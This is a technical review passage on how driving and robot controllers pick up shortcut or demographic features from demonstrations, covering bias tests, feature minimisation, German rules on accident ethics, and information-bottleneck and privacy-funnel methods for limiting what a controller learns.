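Driving researchers have mostly tried to make the controller depend less on the car's own motion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) includes a short survey that describes one approach, randomly dropping the record of past motion during training. De Haan and colleagues found that this helped in their two control tasks, but clearly less than their own method did.

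Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, trained a planner to subtract from its features whatever the general context would predict, so that it would not, for example, slow down at every junction merely because other cars often brake there. They measured how much the planner depended on the car's own speed by giving it false speeds. With the speed set to zero, the average error of the planned path rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres for the original planner and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres for theirs.

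Tang and colleagues interpret the smaller rise as weaker dependence on a shortcut, but both errors grew about ninefold. Giving the planner a false speed of zero is also a poor test of a shortcut, because a planner needs the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds. The new planner had a clearer advantage when the false speed was an unrealistic 100 metres per second, with an error of 6.01 metres against 18.31.

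### Does this still happen?

Some recent models show the same pattern. The driving model that He and colleagues tested made only slightly worse predictions on recorded drives without its camera image, presumably because the record of the car's own motion was enough. In robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions, the shortcut is often visual. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reviews evidence that such robots can ignore the instruction when the scene alone determines what to do. On this account, extra training data helps only if it varies the relevant feature, so more recordings with the dashboard in view would not teach a car to ignore the brake light.

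In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) created this variation by altering the appearance of recorded robot movements. Their robots succeeded in 69.1 percent of tests with changed visual conditions, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative.

Other evidence suggests that extra inputs do less damage than the 2019 results imply. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a small network could predict a robot's next action from its previous one alone, and compared this with the human demonstrations. Older controllers were more predictable than the humans, which suggests that they copied their own previous actions. Diffusion policies, a newer type that generates movements by gradually removing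 noise, had the opposite fault. Their actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the humans' by this measure, even though they received a long history.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 controllers for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that a longer history often did no harm. On two tasks it hurt performance when demonstrations were scarce, but the gap shrank with more data. One common network design failed badly with long histories. The researchers add that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. So the risk that extra inputs make a controller worse, as in the brake-light problem, depends on the task, the data and the network.

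### When the demonstrators treat people differently

Human drivers do not always treat pedestrians equally. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three white men make a total of 88 attempts to cross a street while observers recorded what 173 drivers did. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32 percent longer. The men wore identical clothing, according to the transport research institute NITC.

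A second experiment, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), had one Black woman and one white woman cross roads in Las Vegas. According to Denning's summary in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, there was no significant racial difference at the crossing in a low-income neighbourhood. More cars drove through the crossing while the Black woman was in the road in the high-income neighbourhood than in the low-income one, but this was not true for the white woman. Because there was only one woman of each race, something other than race could explain this.

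If a controller is trained on recordings of biased drivers who respond to skin tone, then skin tone, unlike the brake light, is a true cause of the actions in the data. A method that looks for the true causes of the demonstrators' actions would keep it, and asking the demonstrators what they would do would confirm it. Test runs would eliminate it only if the reward counted unequal treatment as a failure.

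The controller can learn the bias only if a cue to the attribute, or a proxy for it, improves its predictions beyond what the other features allow. In symbols, I(A;D|W) must be above zero, where A is the attribute, D is the human driver's action and W is everything else the controller uses. Suppose two groups are equally common and drivers stop for 80 percent of one and 60 percent of the other in otherwise identical situations. Without the attribute, the best prediction is a 70 percent chance of stopping for everyone, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about each driver's action. Knowing the group reduces this to 0.846 bits. The gain is only 0.035 bits per encounter, which the controller may not pick up from a small dataset, so collecting more data makes it easier to learn a bias that the drivers really have.

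The bias also depends on how the controller turns its prediction into an action. If it always takes the most likely action, it will stop for everyone in this example, and the bias will disappear. But if drivers stop for 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, a controller following the same rule will stop for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

Unbiased drivers can produce a similar result. If older people mostly cross at traffic lights, where drivers have to stop, a controller that has trouble detecting the lights may learn to stop for people who look older instead. It might then fail to stop for a younger person at the same crossing.

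No published study has shown that a vehicle in public service learned to treat pedestrians differently by race, sex or age. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* points out that the studies behind accusations of racism against Waymo concern how well algorithms detect people in camera images. They did not examine how Waymo's cars behave. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports that a *Washington Post* columnist found that Waymo's cars often failed to stop when he stepped into a crossing. He did not compare how the cars treated different groups of people.

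Waymo's reply to the columnist suggests one way a car could be biased without any personal information about the pedestrian. The company said its cars look for signs that someone intends to cross, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't. If human drivers in the next lane stop less often for Black pedestrians, a car that follows their behavior could do the same. Removing skin tone from the camera features would not prevent this. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but a test of Waymo's cars would need to record what nearby drivers did.

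### Testing whether an attribute affects the action

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a precise definition of a controller that ignores irrelevant features. Let s stand for everything that should determine the action, and t for everything else. The controller passes if

P(action | do(s, t)) = P(action | do(s, t′))

for every s and every pair of values t and t′. In other words, changing the irrelevant features must never change how likely each action is. A controller that never brakes also passes, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of driving quality.

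The most direct way to apply this definition is to change only the attribute, which is easy in written scenes like those Yoldas and colleagues used. Besides the differences by gender, they found that Qwen-3 chose to stop for only 10 percent of pedestrians described as "paralysed". With thousands of scenes per label, the test can also detect small effects, such as differences of about half a percentage point by religion for GPT-4o.

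Photographs were harder to test because Yoldas and colleagues had no pairs showing the same scene with different people, so they asked vision-language models to judge each pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, whether the car should stop. They counted only scenes in which the model had judged that the person intended to cross and that stopping was necessary. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of the people it judged to have fair white skin and none of those it judged to have dark skin. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35 percent of women and 28 percent of men, whereas the text model Qwen-3 had stopped less often for women.

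This is weaker evidence than the written test. A pedestrian in shadow may look darker and also be harder to see, so lighting alone could link the two answers. The models were also very poor at the basic task, with median stopping rates between 1 and 30 percent in scenes they had just classified as requiring a stop. They were trained mainly on general text and images, so their biases are not evidence of what a controller would learn from recorded driving.

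Another approach is to remove the attribute and compare the actions. The OREO researchers trained a Pong controller with the on-screen score visible, and it played badly when they hid the score. A controller trained without the score played well whether or not the score was visible, so the score was unnecessary. The second comparison is important because an input that merely looks strange can make a controller fail, as the false speed of zero did with the planner. But a controller retrained without skin tone may use a proxy such as clothing and treat people much as before.

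A third approach compares results across groups of real people without changing anything. *AutoTrust* (2024) does this for questions about driving scenes and reports that general-purpose vision-language models were about 5 to 10 percent more accurate for younger pedestrians than for older ones. This gap is in the models' answers, not in driving actions, and the comparison does not show whether age itself caused it.

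### What chest X-rays add

Medical researchers face the same question when a network that detects disease also encodes a patient's race or sex. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines it in two public collections of chest X-rays. Earlier work had, in effect, trained a probe to predict race from the features of a network that detects disease. The study concludes that this is not enough to show whether the network uses race for its diagnosis. As in the face classifiers, the information can lie in directions that do not affect the final output.

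The researchers compared error rates across groups instead, but first corrected for differences between the patients. Suppose a network detects a disease in 90 percent of affected patients over 60 and 70 percent of younger ones, whatever their race. If 80 percent of the affected patients in one racial group are over 60, and 40 percent in another, the detection rates will be 86 and 78 percent. Age alone produces this eight-point gap, which could be mistaken for racial bias. The gap disappears if the researchers resample the test set so that both groups have the same mix of ages.

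In the real X-rays, correcting for differences in population and disease prevalence removed only part of the gap between groups. The rest could come from the model's use of race, from differences the correction missed, or from both. The researchers then trained networks to predict disease, race and sex together and inspected how the features encoded each. If the features that separate sick from healthy patients also separate racial groups, the diagnosis may depend on race.

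A fair comparison of how often delivery robots stop for different groups would need similar corrections for the type of crossing, the light, the traffic and how each person approached the kerb. A company could control most of these on a test track by having different people make the same crossing at the same speed, much as Goddard and colleagues did with human drivers.

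## Deciding which features a task needs

Feature minimisation is a procedure for finding the smallest set of inputs with which a controller can still do its job. Engineers state the task and how much performance they are willing to lose, then list the candidate features. They remove features one at a time and in groups, retrain the controller each time, and keep the smallest set that meets the target. If F is the full list, S is a subset of it and L(S) is the error of a controller trained on S, the problem is to

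minimise |S| subject to L(S) − L(F) ≤ α

where |S| is the number of features in S and α is the acceptable loss.

Engineers need to test removing features in groups because one feature can substitute for another. Suppose the delivery robot's object list includes both a height and a "child" label. Removing either one may do no harm because the robot can use the other, so engineers who tested them one at a time would conclude that both are unnecessary. If both are removed, the robot may fail to anticipate that a child will run into the road.

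An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose 1,000 recorded encounters include ten in which a child runs out, and without height the robot brakes too late in five of them. The overall error rises by only half a percentage point, which is acceptable if α is 1 percent. A better target therefore sets a separate limit for each type of situation g:

L_g(S) − L_g(F) ≤ α_g.

Ten examples are too few to check such a limit. Even if the robot handled all ten correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row, so engineers would probably need simulations or staged tests.

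Retraining a model on every subset of features takes a lot of compute, so a common shortcut is to shuffle one feature's values among the examples and measure how much worse the existing model performs. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) applies this to five models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross, and finds that the scores are more reliable when calculated separately for different traffic contexts. However, shuffling measures only how much a trained model relies on a feature, and a model retrained without that feature might still be able to do the task.

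The procedure suits an object list, whose columns have names, better than an embedding.

### Choosing features for each person

A feature can decide the outcome for one person and be irrelevant for another. In *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), Tran and Fioretto illustrate this with a model that approves a loan if

1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

where every feature lies between −1 and 1. The lender already knows each applicant's job score, but location and income are sensitive. An applicant with a job score of 1.0 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, because the total cannot fall below zero. For an applicant with a job score of −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. If this applicant reveals a location score of 1.0, the total can be at most −0.9, so the lender can refuse the loan without asking about income.

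Tran and Fioretto call the revealed features R a core feature set if

Pr(f(X_U, X_R = x_R) = ỹ) ≥ 1 − δ

for some decision ỹ. Here f is the model, U is the set of features still hidden and δ is the acceptable chance that revealing them would change the decision. Their algorithm uses what it already knows to estimate the likely values of each hidden feature. It then asks for the feature that should leave the least uncertainty about the decision, updates its estimates, and stops when it has a core feature set. In their tests, people could reveal as little as 10 percent of their information without any loss of accuracy. On a credit dataset, most people needed to reveal at most two sensitive features, and many needed to reveal none.

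These figures count only the features that applicants reveal, and leave out what someone could infer from them. The algorithm estimates hidden features from revealed ones, so a lender may still be able to estimate an applicant's income fairly accurately even if the applicant never states it. The method also reproduces the decisions of the full model, including any unfair ones.

A robot's camera records all of a pedestrian's visible features at once, but its perception module could work in stages and estimate age only when the estimate might change the robot's action. It would then not estimate the age of someone walking away on the far pavement. But the extra stage takes time, which the robot may not have when it needs to brake.

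### Why fewer features may not protect privacy

Privacy law in Europe and California includes the principle of data minimisation, which Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe as collecting only the data strictly necessary for a task. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested whether following it makes people harder to identify. They worked with training data and decided separately for each person which entries to keep. Their table B has a row for each of n people and a column for each of p features, with a 1 wherever they keep the entry. The problem is to

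minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂) − J(θ*) ≤ α, where θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ).

The term ‖B‖₁ counts the entries kept, and xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ is person i's record with the other entries blanked out. The model θ̂ is trained on the reduced data and θ* on the full data. The function ℓ gives the error on one record, and J is the average error on the full records. Ten people with ten features each allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables B, so Ganesh and colleagues used approximate methods.

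Researchers searched for entries they could discard from the records of 11,162 bank customers, and found they could drop more than 80 percent while losing only 2 percent in accuracy. When they repeated the search five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, no two results overlapped by more than 25.51 percent. Two random selections of that size would share about 25 percent of their entries. So even a successful search does not show that the entries it keeps are necessary.

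They then simulated an attacker who tries to match people's original records to the reduced ones. The attacker scores 1 for ranking the right record first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. On a collection of handwritten digits, the average score stayed close to 1 for most reduction methods, even with about 80 percent of the data removed. Dropping whole features gave little protection on either dataset, because the remaining features could still distinguish one record from the others. The test assumes an attacker who already has the complete originals, which few real attackers would have. But a robot that discards faces and keeps height, gait and route may still have enough data to recognise someone.

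Choosing features with privacy in mind worked better. When Ganesh and colleagues prioritised removing features with many distinct values, they cut the matching score on the digits by more than half at the same accuracy. They also warn that minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority, which may leave minorities more exposed. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies a similar approach to software that detects unusual events in video. It measures detection performance and privacy leakage for each setting, then chooses among the settings where neither can improve without making the other worse.

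### Asking people which features matter

If two features always occur together in the training data, removing features and retraining cannot show which one matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the space beside the bowl and fail when someone takes the bowl away.

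They let the teacher point out what is relevant. The teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects before demonstrating the task, and names objects aloud while demonstrating it. Software finds these objects in the camera pictures and blacks out everything else. The robot learns from the masked pictures, and part of its embedding has to match the positions of the markers. A second network then learns to produce the same embedding from the full picture by minimising ‖f(y′) − c(y)‖², where f is the first network, applied to the masked picture y′, and c is the second, applied to the full picture y. After training, the robot needs neither markers nor spoken instructions.

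In one simulated test, the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table, and the robot then had to pick it up from the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the five other methods each succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. CIVIL had also trained on extra pictures of randomly arranged tables, labelled with the block's position, which probably explains part of its lead.

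Dai and colleagues also argue that robots learn faster from fewer features. They support this with a proof about linear regression, where the extra error from estimating d weights from N demonstrations is roughly σ²d/N, with σ² measuring the noise in the demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only in proportion to d, although the paper claims to prove that it grows exponentially. Linear growth is still a reason to prefer fewer features, but a weaker one.

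The method assumes that teachers know what guides their actions and will report it. Drivers who stop less often for Black pedestrians are unlikely to name skin tone as a reason. Masking, like gaze tracking, also cannot hide a pedestrian's skin tone or sex without hiding the pedestrian. The trained robot still receives the full image and has only learned to ignore parts of it, so the data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee that the masked details have no effect.

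### Does a driving controller need a pedestrian's age?

People who disagree about whether a task needs age as a feature often apply different standards. Age is statistically useful if it improves predictions, and necessary if no set of features without it can meet the task's performance target. Neither standard determines whether using age is legal or ethical.

Researchers have long treated age as a useful predictor. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) lists age and gender among the characteristics that studies of crossing have always examined, and the survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reports that people tend to walk more slowly as they age. The evidence on the decision to cross is less consistent. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two experiments with simulated traffic in Caen, France.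 In one, with 78 participants, older people chose larger gaps between vehicles but set off sooner. In the other, with 67 participants, older people behaved much like younger ones on a single-lane, one-way street. These findings concern older adults, so they provide little evidence about children.

The traffic situation also helps predict whether a pedestrian will cross. *Wait or cross?* includes a study of 330 pedestrians in Kunming, China, who accepted gaps averaging 8.8 seconds and rejected gaps averaging 5.3 seconds. Their choices also depended on how long they had waited and how fast the vehicle was approaching, both of which a car can measure without any personal information.

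The strongest reason to give the controller people's ages comes from traffic law. Germany's traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help. Its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), now requires driverless vehicles to obey the rules that apply to drivers. Austria's code, as reproduced on the legal website JUSLINE, lets road users trust others to follow the rules, except for children, people with a white stick and people with obvious physical impairments. All these groups have visible signs that a driver can react to. A "child" label would also be easier to audit than a controller that infers childhood from height, and it could avoid mistaking a short adult for a child. But an age estimate can be wrong, and a tall ten-year-old mislabeled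 as an adult would lose protection.

Another option is to give the controller only predicted motion, since braking depends mainly on where people will be. A separate component could use age to calculate, for example, a 5 percent chance that someone will be in the car's path within two seconds, and pass on only that number. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) covers behaviour these predictions would have to include, such as starting to cross and then retreating because the gap looks too small. Passing on only the prediction gives the controller less personal information, but the system still estimates age, and the prediction is a proxy for it.

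Predicted motion also leaves out how badly a collision would injure someone. An older person may walk predictably but still suffer more than a younger person from the same impact. Under the EU's approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, a vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should take the "vulnerability of road users" into account. That could refer to frailty, or to pedestrians having less protection than people in cars.

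The controller could also receive neither age nor predictions based on it, and treat every pedestrian as someone who might run out. This avoids mistakes about age and extends to everyone the caution that Austrian law reserves for certain groups. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk* (2026), Maxwell reports that a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen on a crossing in San Francisco. The father said the car nearly hit her, and Waymo said it would not have hit her. A rule to stop well short of anyone on a crossing would apply to her without an age estimate. The main drawback is delay, and German law also prohibits obstructing traffic by driving too slowly without good reason.

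### How the target changes the answer

Much depends on how the task is defined. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, but just over 5 metres from 20. If a child runs out 7 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time, but it takes 18 seconds to drive 100 metres instead of 12.

If the task is to stop for anyone who runs out 7 metres ahead, the car has to slow down near every pedestrian, so it doesn't need their ages. Suppose the company instead wants as few collisions as possible with an average delay of at most one second per 100 metres. On a street with pedestrians all along it, slowing down for everyone adds six seconds per 100 metres. If one 100-metre stretch in ten has a child on it, slowing down only for children adds an average of 0.6 seconds. If children are also much more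 likely than adults to run out, the limit on delay means the car needs age or a proxy for it.

The choice of α has a similar effect. If α is zero, any feature whose removal increases the error even slightly counts as necessary. According to the 2018 survey, men and women differ in their motives for obeying traffic law, so a strict enough target might make a pedestrian's sex a necessary feature. A company that sets its own target can therefore justify almost any useful feature as necessary, unless someone separately decides which features are permissible.

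### Germany's rule on unavoidable accidents

The best-known restriction on using age comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that Germany's transport minister appointed. Its ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, panel member Christoph Lütge says that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by age, because human dignity is inviolable.

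The commission's report draws on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, since this would treat them as mere instruments. The report does allow manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of injuries, if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which benefits everyone in advance but may harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Its members did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger.

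German law now has a similar prohibition. Under the Road Traffic Act, if a driverless vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh lives differently based on personal characteristics. The EU's approval rules contain almost the same requirement.

None of these texts prohibits a car from recognising a child and slowing down before an accident becomes unavoidable. Under the commission's fifth rule, driving should be "defensive and anticipatory" and pose little risk to vulnerable road users. So a car can be allowed to use age to choose its speed even if it is not allowed to use age to choose whom to hit.

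An engineer could try to follow both rules by giving a "child" label to the component that sets the car's speed but not to the one that plans emergency manoeuvres. This would be difficult in a planner such as DrivoR, which scores all its candidate paths from the same embedding. Ordinary driving can also shift risk between people, long before any accident is unavoidable. For example, a car that moves away from a child on one side of a narrow street gets closer to an adult on the other. The ninth rule does not cover such shifts, but they may conflict with the commission's condition that programming should lower everyone's risk equally.

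## Limiting how much information reaches the controller

Engineers can limit how much information about the picture an embedding contains, and train the perception module to make the best use of that limited capacity. The limit applies to the whole embedding because its numbers are unlabelled, and engineers cannot check each one to see whether the task needs it.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) turned this idea into an optimisation problem in *The information bottleneck method*. They look for a short code for one signal that keeps as much information as possible about another. The user chooses the second signal, so the method does not inherently favour privacy. One of their examples is the information that a picture of a face gives about the person's name.

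For the delivery robot, let X be the camera picture, Z the embedding and Y the fact that the controller needs, here whether a pedestrian will step into the road. The perception module turns each picture into an embedding with some randomness, which the probabilities p(z|x) describe. Training looks for the p(z|x) that maximises

I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X).

The first term is the number of bits the embedding carries about stepping out. The second counts all the bits it carries about the picture, useful or not, and each of these lowers the objective by β. A useful bit also adds 1, for a net change of 1 − β, while a bit about shirt colour adds nothing to offset the β. If β is zero, discarding information never raises the objective. If β is 1 or more, sending nothing maximizes it, because the data-processing inequality keeps I(Z;Y) at or below I(Z;X).

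The penalty β on each bit passed to the controller also affects cues that help only occasionally. Suppose that children are 10 percent of pedestrians, and that half of the children and a fifth of the adults step out. Then 23 percent of pedestrians step out, which leaves 0.778 bits of uncertainty about whether any one of them will. Learning whether the pedestrian is a child reduces this to 0.750 bits, a gain of 0.028, but recording that fact takes 0.469 bits. If the module has no other cue, passing on this one in full improves the objective only when β is below 0.028/0.469, or 0.06. Because the objective is an average, a strict bottleneck could drop a cue that is vital in a few cases.

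Published versions differ in where they put β. Tishby and colleagues attached it to the term for useful information, so in their formula a higher β keeps more information. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) compares several versions, including Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, which penalises only surplus information, I(X;Z|Y). This is the information Z still carries about the picture once Y is known.

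A simpler approach is to limit the number of possible messages. As *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes, a code with |T| possible values carries at most log |T| of information. A module that can send only eight messages therefore reveals at most three bits per message, no matter how developers train it.

### From the formula to a training loss

Calculating I(Z;X) exactly for camera images would require knowing the probability of every possible image. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exact objective with a bound that a network can estimate from examples.

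For the useful term, a second network, the decoder q(y|z), learns to predict Y from the embedding Z. The average of its error, −ln q(y|z), can't be smaller than the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known, so a low average error guarantees that Z carries at least a certain amount of information about Y.

For the penalty, the method compares the embeddings of each picture with a fixed reference distribution r(z), which is the same for all pictures. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖r), which measures how much the distribution p differs from r and is zero only if they match. Averaged over pictures, it is never smaller than I(Z;X), so keeping it low also keeps I(Z;X) low. For N training examples, the loss to minimise is

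L = (1/N) Σᵢ ( E[−ln q(yᵢ|z)] + β D(p(z|xᵢ) ‖ r(z)) )

where E averages over the random embeddings of picture i.

In the common set-up that *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes out, the network produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the embedding, then draws the number at random from that bell curve. The reference is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The penalty for each number is then

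½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, but then the number is pure noise. To convey anything, the network has to move the mean or reduce the noise. For example, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 give a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The penalty is the same whether the number describes a pedestrian's position or shirt, so only the prediction error favors keeping one over the other.

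### Details unrelated to the task

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a limit on how much irrelevant detail can survive compression. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the picture but is independent of the task, so that I(Y;N) = 0. They call an embedding sufficient if it keeps everything the picture reveals about the task, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). For every nuisance and every sufficient embedding,

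I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the total information in the embedding minus the part the task needs. Z depends on N and Y only through the picture, so I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;N,Y), which equals I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Because Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which for a sufficient embedding is I(X;Y). Rearranging gives the bound I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

Suppose the picture is enough to tell whether a pedestrian will step out, so I(X;Y) is 0.778 bits, and shirt colour has nothing to do with it. An embedding with 1 bit about the picture can contain at most 0.222 bits about shirt colour. If the embedding has 1,000 bits, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Achille and Soatto also show that the embedding's information about some nuisance variable always comes close to the limit, so surplus information must be about something irrelevant to the task.

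The bound applies only to sufficient embeddings, which the bottleneck produces only as β approaches zero. At any practical value of β, training may discard some useful information as well. More importantly for personal attributes, the bound does not cover anything correlated with the task. Shirt colour may be a nuisance for the robot, but age is correlated with its task because children step out more often.

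### When the task itself reveals age

In the example, 22 percent of pedestrians who step out are children, compared with 6.5 percent of those who stay on the pavement. Knowing whether a pedestrian steps out therefore gives 0.028 of the 0.469 bits needed to determine whether that pedestrian is a child. By the data-processing inequality, any embedding from which the controller can determine who steps out reveals at least this much about age.

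This is a small leak. Anyone guessing a pedestrian's age group from it would still say "adult" every time. An argument like the one for nuisances also gives an upper limit for a sufficient embedding, where A is age:

I(Z;A) ≤ I(A;Y) + I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

An ideal bottleneck could thus reduce the leak to 0.028 bits, but no further without losing information about who steps out.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated how much accuracy must be lost to remove the leak completely. If a prediction is independent of group membership, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. Here the difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15 percent or more. This is because an age-independent prediction flags the same share r of children and adults, so it must be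 wrong for at least |0.5 − r| of the children and |0.2 − r| of the adults, and these add up to 0.3 or more for every r. The same limit applies to an embedding that is independent of age, since every prediction made from it is also independent of age.

Developers can choose which group bears the errors. If the system flags 20 percent of each group, it can be right about every adult but must miss at least three in five of the children who step out. Since children are a tenth of pedestrians, its overall error rate can still be as low as 3 percent. Zhao and Gordon warn that a small overall error can hide a large one for a minority. If the system flags half of each group instead, it can catch everyone who steps out, but it will raise false alarms for 30 percent of adults. Its overall error rate is then 27 percent, but it would be much better for a robot that can slow down without serious consequences.

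The bound uses a system with perfect foresight as its baseline, and no real predictor has that. If a predictor is already wrong about 20 percent of each group, the two error rates add up to 0.4, and the bound does not prove that hiding age would make the predictor worse.

### The privacy funnel

The bottleneck penalises all information about the picture equally. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, studied the case in which only one attribute is private and the rest of the data is useful. Their privacy funnel chooses Z to

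minimise I(A;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

where R is the amount of information that must get through. The bottleneck makes I(X;Z) small, while the funnel keeps it large and reduces only the information about A.

Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that low mutual information I(A;Z) limits what any observer can infer about A from Z, for any bounded measure of the observer's success. This is much stronger evidence than one probe's failure to recover A. Finding the best Z is harder because the problem can have many local optima, and their algorithm is guaranteed only to find one of them.

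The strictest setting, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy, requires I(A;Z) = 0. In the pedestrian example, a module that knows both who is a child and who will step out can achieve it with three messages:

| Message | Share of children | Share of adults | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will step out" | 20% | 20% | Only people who step out |
| "Uncertain" | 30% | 30% | Children who step out, adults who do not |
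| "Will stay" | 50% | 50% | Only people who do not step out |

Each message is equally common in both age groups, so the messages reveal nothing about age. They still provide 0.637 of the 0.778 bits about whether someone will step out, which is the most that any age-independent message can provide here. A robot that slows down for the first two messages will slow down for everyone who steps out.

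This scheme has two drawbacks. First, the module has to determine age in order to hide it. If it knew only who would step out, any useful message would reveal something about age, so to hide age it would have to send the same message for every pedestrian. Second, age is no longer hidden once someone sees what the pedestrian does, because anyone marked "uncertain" who then steps out is certainly a child. A company that stored the messages with the outcomes would therefore have a record that some of these pedestrians were children.

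Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, combined perfect privacy with a limit on total information. In August 2026 they published a method to

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(A;Z) = 0.

The limit R matters only when it is below a critical rate, the smallest amount of information that allows the best perfectly private result. In the example, this rate is 0.750 bits if the picture contains only age and stepping out. Above the critical rate, standard linear programming solves the problem. Below it, the module has to give up additional useful information, and earlier work had no numerical method with a convergence guarantee for this case.

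Zhong and colleagues' algorithm splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in turn. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process settles on a solution that meets the mathematical requirements for an optimum. A local optimum also meets these requirements, so the solution may not be the best one overall. The method also needs a finite list of possible inputs and their exact probabilities, which suits a small table of categories but not camera images. A driving system would first have to estimate a few categories from the image, and any errors in those estimates would affect the result.

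### Penalising information in a controller

The value of age in the bottleneck objective was tiny because the objective measured average uncertainty. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, measured the cost of the robot's actions instead. They modeled their approach on how people catch a ball. People move to keep the ball at a constant angle in their view, which takes them to where it lands. They need only that angle, not a full description of the scene that includes the ball's speed and the wind.

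Their method chooses both the compressed variables and the controller to

minimise Σₜ ( E[cₜ] + (1/β) I(xₜ;x̃ₜ) )

where xₜ is the full state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, x̃ₜ is the compressed version that the controller receives and cₜ is the cost. Here a higher β makes information cheaper. Engineers set the costs, so they can make hitting a child as expensive as they like, and the method will then keep any cue that prevents it.

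Pacelli and Majumdar also prove a limit on how badly the controller can do when its sensors behave differently from the model used in design. Let pₜ be the joint distribution of states, compressed variables and actions in the design model, and p̃ₜ the one in use. If D(p̃ₜ‖pₜ) ≤ (1/β) I(xₜ;x̃ₜ) at every step, then

Σₜ E[cₜ in use] ≤ Σₜ ( ρ(cₜ) + (1/β) I(xₜ;x̃ₜ) ), where ρ(c) = ln E[eᶜ] in the design model.

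The quantity ρ gives extra weight to rare, high-cost outcomes. If the cost is 1 in 99 percent of cases and 5 in the rest, the average is 1.04 but ρ is 1.43. The proof combines a standard inequality, E[c in use] ≤ ρ(c) + D(p̃‖p), with the assumed limit on D.

Less information lowers the bound but also reduces the size of the change that the theorem covers. With no information, D has to be zero, so the theorem covers no change in the distribution. A controller that ignores its sensors meets this condition when a sensor fails, because the failure does not affect its actions, but the theorem would give it no protection against a change in how the robot moves.

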